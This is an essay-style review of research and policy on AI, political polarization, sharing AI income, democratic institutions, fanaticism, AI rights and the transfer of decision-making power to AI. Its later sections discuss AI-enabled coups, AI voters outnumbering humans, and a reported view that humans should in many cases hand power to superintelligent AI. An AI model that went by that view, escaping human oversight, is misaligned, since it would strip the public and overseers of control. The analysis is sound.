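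AI has made good arguments easy to produce, but people's attention is still scarce. If one voter in twenty agreed to an open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points, national opinion would move by only about 1 point. A party also gains little from a persuasive AI advocate if its opponents have an equally good one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. A government that controlled those companies would be in much the same position as Kunievsky's single leader.

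### Changing opinions and raising hostility

Both sets of experiments measured whether AI could change people's opinions or donations. The third step requires AI to make people hate or fear their opponents, and the researchers in both sets never instructed an AI to do that. A person can change her mind about a basic income without feeling any differently about the people who disagree with her.

A trial on the social network X came closer to testing hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week in the summer of 2024, they moved such posts up or down in the feeds of American partisans, 1,256 of whom completed the study. People who saw more of these posts felt about 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party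 on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw fewer felt about 2.1 degrees warmer. The researchers equate each change with three to four years of the long-run American trend. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds.

In this trial the AI only chose among posts already circulating on X, and the final survey came the day after the trial ended, so the results don't show how long the feelings lasted. But a feed has an advantage over a chatbot for anyone who wants to spread hostility, because it can show political posts to users who haven't brought up politics. The experiments on partisan hostility and norms described earlier give some reason to doubt that colder feelings alone would make people accept breaches of democratic rules.

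Political opinions can also become more polarized while hostility falls. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compares millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, but the discussion became less hostile. Comments that AI had probably helped to write tended to agree politely with whatever post they were answering. The evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's, because the researchers had to infer AI use from the style of the comments, and other things changed in the same months.

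### Chatbots that reduce division

Other researchers have used AI to bring people together. Much of the interest in this work began with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested in 2024. It read the opinions of a group's members and drafted statements they could all support. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the machine found common ground better than human mediators did and left groups less divided than before.

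More recent trials have had people talk to a chatbot that plays a political opponent. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of 3,960 American partisans. On average, participants considered three minutes of conversation with a real opponent as unpleasant as nearly ten minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with five minutes when the opponent was an AI. Ten minutes with the chatbot made people feel 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. In another study, 67 percent of those who had talked to it about immigration then chose to talk to a real opponent, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs. But in the study that followed people for a week, most of the added warmth was gone by the end.

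*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) separately varied a chatbot's claimed party and its opinion in conversations with 1,983 Americans. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that claimed to share their party and agreed with them. Relative to that group, affective polarization fell most, by about 5 points, when the chatbot claimed to belong to the other party but agreed with the participant. It also fell when the chatbot claimed to belong to the participant's party but disagreed, mainly because people came to like their own side less. Participants' policy views did not change. After a month, almost all the effects had disappeared.

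Changes in opinion may last longer than changes in feeling. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that a chatbot brought Americans' opinions on contentious issues closer together and that the effect was still present a month later. Paid human persuaders and a plain text worked about as well. If hostility fades as quickly as warmth does, a leader would have to reach people repeatedly to keep them angry.

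The chatbot's task also matters. In two experiments with 5,000 participants, *Beyond argumentation* tested a chatbot that asked people to set out the arguments for their own position. The chatbot moderated extreme views on a gun policy more than reflective writing did. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) had 527 Americans either argue with a chatbot or write an essay alone. Overall, the chatbot was no better at improving feelings toward opponents. Among people defending their own views, those who argued with the chatbot ended up less supportive of democratic norms than those who wrote an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so this result is uncertain.

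A chatbot can also misrepresent the people it imitates. The chatbots used by Lira Luttges and colleagues expressed more extreme views on the environment than real Republicans and Democrats did. They still made Democrats' beliefs about Republicans more accurate, because those beliefs had been even more exaggerated. But if a chatbot exaggerated its party's willingness to break democratic rules, a user who had judged that party fairly could become more afraid of it.

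## Proposals for governing advanced AI

A friendly conversation with a chatbot can soften partisan feelings for about a week. People who worry about advanced AI have proposed longer-lasting protections that rely on money, laws and institutions. Few of these people had the claim about abundance in mind. Some of their proposals would block one of the claim's four steps, but the best-known ones would help bring about the first step.

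### Sharing the income from AI

Two leading AI companies have suggested how governments might spread the gains from AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offered several ideas for further study. According to Andy Hall's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, they included public wealth funds (which invest money for a whole population, as Norway's does) and taxes on computing power. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a national fund that AI companies would help to finance, a tax on robots, and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), citizens would also directly receive part of the income from AI-driven growth.

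In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and tied support to the unemployment rate. Fortune (2026) reported that it considers rates of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, governments would start now with investment accounts and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. They would expand unemployment benefits in a deep recession, and turn to new taxes and something like a basic income only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Anthropic says it is less certain what to do in that last case.

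None of this would block any of the four steps. A generous wealth fund would complete the first step by making people secure. Its political benefit would be to prevent the insecurity that, on the rival view, causes identity conflict, and the studies of robots and radical-right voting give good reason to want that. But if comfort itself turns voters toward identity, a successful fund would start the process.

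A dividend might still slow the second step by giving voters a reason to keep arguing about money. Alaska set up a public fund for part of its oil income in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship two years later after promising to restore it, and the size of the dividend has been a central issue in state politics since. Alaskans of every religion and ethnic group have the same stake in that argument. But many of them need the money, and people who already had everything they needed might care less.

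Alaska also tried to favour some citizens over others. Its original plan paid $50 for each year a person had lived there since statehood in 1959, so a newcomer would have received $50 and the longest-standing residents $1,050. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982, and the state then paid everyone the same amount. A national AI fund would need a similar safeguard against favouritism. Even a fair national fund would leave out foreigners. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) describes its principles as global, but its proposal covers only the United States.

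Hall objects that the offer comes from the AI companies. He argues that lasting social contracts come out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and the populist senator Huey Long was demanding something more radical. The AI companies are drafting terms before the people who may lose their jobs have organised, and the companies want to keep their own position in the new economy. Hall compares this to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. He expects the public to demand far more once jobs disappear, such as bans on AI in whole industries or a rule that automation requires workers' consent.

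Germany's experience in the 1880s supports part of this. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced health, accident and old-age insurance largely to draw workers away from socialism. This failed, and the Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from 10 percent in 1887 to 20 percent in 1890. But the insurance survived and grew into Germany's present system, which shows that a program introduced from above can last without winning loyalty for the government that created it. The companies have also been more modest than Hall's comparison suggests. Sam Altman called OpenAI's plan a starting point, and OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to it by June, though the company decides what to do with them.

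Hall would rather have the companies measure AI's effects on jobs and promise now to share profits if unemployment passes a set level. The level matters because Hall expects a two-point rise in unemployment to set off a backlash. US unemployment was 4.3 percent when Anthropic published its June plan, so a rise of that size would take it to 6.3 percent. Anthropic links expanded unemployment benefits to a rate of 10 percent, so the backlash could come long before the benefits expand.

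### Liberal institutions after scarcity

*Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib, argues that the world will not need new kinds of government. They define liberalism as markets under democratic control. They point out that Karl Marx correctly saw dangers in industrial capitalism, such as low wages and concentrated wealth, but did not foresee how elections, unions and welfare states would address them. They think writers on advanced AI are making the same mistake.

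They also doubt that scarcity will end, because people may always want a little more of one thing than another, and a growing population could absorb much of the extra output. If so, people will still need prices and trade. This is a fair point about markets, but the claim about abundance requires only that people stop worrying about necessities.

Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy rests partly on what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that people who reason in good faith still reach different moral views. Elections give each group some influence, legislatures let groups bargain, and rights protect the losers, who can also hope to reverse any policy later. Goldstein and Salib expect these features to become more valuable as weapons grow more destructive and as enhanced humans and AI systems widen the range of disagreement.

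If they are right, liberal institutions would block the third and fourth steps. Voters who knew that a defeat was temporary, and that their rights would survive it, would have little reason to see an election as a threat to their way of life or to excuse cheating by their own side. The long survival of rich democracies is the best evidence for this. But the argument assumes that groups take turns in power, or that rights compensate the groups that stay out of power.

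Suppose governing the country is worth 100 a year to a community, and living under another community's government is worth nothing. If the community refuses to accept an election result, it has a 40 percent chance of taking power for good, but it loses 20 a year in trade and skills by breaking with its neighbours. Refusing is worth 20 (40 percent of 100, minus 20). A community that wins half of all elections gets an average of 50 by accepting the results, so it accepts them. A community too small to ever win gets nothing by accepting, so it does better to refuse. The small community would also accept defeat if rights to its own schools and language made life under the other government worth 30, and if it would lose those rights by refusing and failing to take power.

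The Tamils in Ceylon were the smaller community, and the majority took away the rights that might have reconciled them to being a minority. Kanchan Chandra's work on India suggests that majorities shift more easily where voters have several identities. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore strongest in countries where the same people do not always lose. Their argument also depends heavily on the word "reasonable". The third step is a prediction that party leaders will persuade voters to stop treating their opponents as reasonable, and elections can reward leaders who do so.

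Goldstein and Salib also reply to the comparison with oil states. They note that rentier state theory was about money from abroad. If citizens own the AI systems, the government has to tax those citizens, who could shut down production in protest. They argue that if a single company owned all AI labour, voters could seize the company or regulate it heavily. That assumes the government could still enforce its laws against a company that did nearly all of the country's work. And a majority that can seize a company's wealth can also seize a minority's, so the protection again depends on rights.

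### When people no longer need each other

AI may also make it easier for people to break with their neighbours. Some LessWrong commenters worry about this because they think people tolerate one another partly out of mutual need. A religious community that despises its neighbours' morals may still need their doctors, mechanics and customers, but with enough AI labour it could do without them.

Cheaper independence is most dangerous where one group always loses elections. In the example of the small community, suppose AI labour means that breaking away costs 5 instead of 20. Refusing to accept an election result is then worth 35, which is more than the 30 that rights provide, so the community fights. The community that wins half of all elections still accepts defeat, because accepting is worth 50 and refusing is worth 35.

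This also weakens one of Goldstein and Salib's own arguments. They expect open debate to improve people's morals in the long run, because groups that cut themselves off will fall behind. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there, but with enough AI labour he would live comfortably, and his followers could raise their children without meeting anyone who disagreed.

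Some historical evidence supports the idea that dependence encourages tolerance. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Saumitra Jha (2013) studied South Asian towns. Muslim merchants in medieval ports had trading connections across the Indian Ocean that Hindus could not easily replace, so each community gained from the other's presence. Between 1850 and 1950, these ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than comparable towns.

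But European traders had broken the Muslim merchants' hold on overseas trade about two centuries before that period. The two communities had built organisations and customs for sharing the gains from trade, and the peace outlasted its original cause. If people in rich countries have built similar habits while they depended on one another, AI might take generations to undo them. A group that no longer needs its neighbours may also be content to leave them alone, as a sect might if it wants a valley to itself. This would not help two communities that claim the same capital city.

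### Quotas, federalism and limits on power

Countries that already have deep divisions have tried many ways of reassuring minorities. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2016), in *Powersharing and Democratic Survival*, compared the results, using data on 19 institutions in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. They sorted these institutions into three types:

- Inclusive power-sharing guarantees particular groups a place in government, for example through reserved seats or a veto.
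- Dispersive power-sharing gives authority to regions, as federal states do.
- Constraining power-sharing limits what anyone in office can do, for example through independent courts, religious freedom and a ban on serving soldiers in the legislature.

The researchers took each democracy in each year and checked whether it was still a democracy five years later. They accounted for income, growth, oil, ethnic diversity and other factors. The five-year gap made them less likely to blame a breakdown on a reform that a government adopted in a crisis.

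Limits on power helped democracies survive whether or not they had recently had a civil war. In countries that had fought a civil war within the past ten years, guaranteed places in government also helped, but federalism made democracies less stable. Neither had a clear effect in other countries.

Graham and colleagues suggest why. Just after a war, a guaranteed share of power can persuade armed leaders to stop fighting. Over time, it entrenches the old group divisions, keeps new parties out and makes it hard for voters to remove anyone. Federalism lets each group withdraw to its own territory, where a local majority may mistreat minorities or try to secede. The paper cites a count in which only four of eleven federations with ethnically defined regions were still united in 2005. Limits on power protect people without assigning them to a group. South Africa's 1996 constitution, for example,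 reassured white citizens and business owners that they would keep their property even though they could not hope to outvote the majority.

For a rich country without a recent civil war, this favours courts and rights over ethnic quotas. Courts and rights would help to block the fourth step, since voters have less to fear from opponents whose power is limited. But few rich democracies broke down in those years, so the evidence comes mostly from poorer countries. The study also measured rules as written, which can differ from practice. Singapore, for example, scores high on limits, although the same party has governed it since 1959. The study also counts a ban on ethnic parties as a limit, though a government can use such a ban against its opponents.

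When courts settle disputes over values, such as whether abortion should be legal, each side has a reason to capture them, as Law and Justice did in Poland. In the United States, Supreme Court appointments have become some of the most bitter contests between the parties. Limits on power do not make voters care less about identity, and they work only as long as both sides prefer independent judges to sympathetic ones.

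### Keeping AI out of fanatics' hands

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an early 2026 essay by David Althaus and co-authors, focuses on the people who might control AI. It defines fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Strong conviction alone does not qualify. Martin Luther King, for example, held radical views for his time but listened to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

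The essay counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68 percent of the deaths, and fanaticism was a major cause of eight of them, including the Holocaust and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. By the authors' estimates, fanatical actors caused 69 percent of all deaths from mass violence since 1800, and democracies caused less than 3 percent. The authors made these classifications themselves and admit that many of their choices are debatable.

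This is good evidence that fanaticism is dangerous, but it does not show that comfort produces fanaticism. Most of the worst regimes, including the Nazis', arose from war, poverty or economic collapse. The essay itself notes that people seem less drawn to fanaticism when growth raises ordinary people's living standards.

To find out whether such attitudes exist today, the authors surveyed 3,082 people in six countries about punishment. They looked for people who agreed that humans should create hell if it does not exist, said that the most evil people should suffer forever, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 percent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. But only 1,084 respondents passed the authors' checks, and many of those still gave inconsistent answers.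 The samples also did not represent whole populations, and people who chose "forever" in an online survey may not actually want to torture anyone.

The essay is more useful on why fanatics refuse to bargain. Some people treat a holy site or a doctrine as a sacred value, which they will not trade for anything. The essay cites a 2007 study by Jeremy Ginges and colleagues on Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Among people who saw the disputed issues as sacred, adding an offer of money to a peace deal increased support for violent opposition to it. Support for violence fell when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. A rich government could therefore do harm by trying to buy off a dispute that an apology or an act of recognition might have eased.

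Althaus and his co-authors recommend both political reforms and controls on AI. They favour proportional representation because parties that need coalition partners have less reason to call everyone else evil, which would work against the third step. They also want governments and companies to prevent coups that use AI, protect AI systems from theft, control access to computing power, and train AI systems to be truthful and compassionate. These measures would make the fourth step less deadly, because a faction that wanted to seize power would lack the means. Althaus and his co-authors think work on these controls would do more good for the same effort than the political reforms, which already attract a lot of money and attention.

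Several readers objected that power matters more than belief. One pointed out that the Mongols tolerated many religions but killed on an enormous scale for conquest. This reader argued that atrocities happen when one side is much stronger than the other, and that people need the power to resist because even a kind ruler may change. One of the authors answered that the values of the strongest power matter most, and that wars between states were rare from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States dominated the world. That period is short, and the United States held regular elections throughout it, so it may be as much evidence for limits on power as for good values.

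Doane, another reader, drew a similar conclusion from the essay's remark that an AI aligned with Stalin would not bring about utopia. Doane argued that if an obedient AI makes a fanatic stronger, society needs rules that keep anyone with such power accountable. The authors also recommend such rules, but Doane would make them central.

Another objection concerns the essay's method of counting. The United States supported anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 that killed between 500,000 and a million people. One author replied that fanatical anti-communism was to blame and that liberal governments had betrayed their principles. Communists defend their own record in the same way. The author's better argument is that elections, courts and a free press give liberal societies ways to expose such crimes and correct themselves, though in this case that happened far too late for the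 victims.

### Whether AI systems should have rights

AI may also create new disputes over values, including one about the status of AI systems themselves. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving these systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

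Goldstein and Salib share the concern about responsibility but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if AI systems develop their own goals, the law should give them rights and duties so that they have a reason to behave well. For instance, an AI that owns money could lose it for breaking a contract. A law could combine parts of both positions by letting an AI hold property while still making the company that built it pay for serious harm. Such rights would not have to include a vote, since companies already have many legal rights but cannot vote.

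Voting would be much harder to settle. Humans are slow and expensive to raise, but anyone with enough computers could make millions of AI systems that shared their politics. In a country with 100 million human voters and a billion AI voters, humans would cast about 9 percent of the votes. Goldstein and Salib suggest several safeguards, including a cap on AI systems' share of the total vote. Even with a cap of 10 percent, AI systems that all voted the same way would decide every election in which the leading side had less than about 55.6 percent of the human vote.

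The disagreement is hardest to settle by compromise when it concerns whether AI systems can suffer. People who believe these systems can feel pain may see their ordinary use as slavery, while people who believe they feel nothing may see giving them rights as a theft from humans. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) consider four futures, depending on whether AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. They judge the worst to be one where AI systems are conscious and society denies it, followed by one where society wrongly believes they are conscious. They also warn that ideological disagreement over the question could make relations between countries less stable. There is no accepted test for consciousness in AI systems, so evidence may not resolve the disagreement.

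Americans already disagree about legal rights for AI, but they don't divide into two clear camps. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, one in five adults thought some existing AI systems were sentient. If AI became sentient, 38 percent would support legal rights for it, but 69 percent wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must hold both opinions. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Republicans control both states, but two laws are too few to show that the parties have taken sides.

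For opinions about AI to work like an identity, people would also have to feel loyalty to those who share their opinions and hostility to those who do not. People attached to particular chatbots show a small sign of loyalty. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, some users mourned it as a friend and campaigned until the company brought it back for paying customers. They were defending a relationship, which people can feel is part of who they are. But the surveys mentioned here asked people for their opinions about AI, not whether they would mind their child marrying someone who disagreed.

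### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed over whether humans should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give AI this power, and in many cases should. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

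Newsweek (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The leaders' public positions are therefore closer than the argument made them seem, although their companies compete and each has a reason to present itself as the defender of human control.

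Amodei's distinction also shows how finely people could divide the issue. A country can let AI drive cars and schedule operations but keep judges and legislators human, or let AI draft a budget that parliament has to approve. Goldstein and Salib similarly suggest that an AI that claims to have worked out what is morally right could argue for its conclusions in public like anyone else, but would have no special power to impose them.

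People cannot split the final say, because either humans can overrule the AI or they cannot. A decision to give up that power might be impossible to reverse. Losers in a liberal democracy are supposed to wait for the next election, but after such a handover, later elections might not matter. Opponents would therefore have reason to treat the vote as their last. Supporters might feel equally strongly if they believed that human leaders were about to start a war that an AI would prevent.

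For now the public mostly agrees. The great majority of Americans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither poll asked directly about giving authority to a superintelligent AI, but with opinion this lopsided, the public is unlikely to split into two large hostile camps. The more immediate risk is a conflict between the public and the small number of people who control the most capable systems and could hand decisions to them without asking the public.

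A larger division could develop between countries. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If some governments relied on AI for major decisions and others refused, people could come to see their country's choice as part of its national character. However, the survey measured excitement and worry, and many people who are excited about AI may still want a human to make the final decision.
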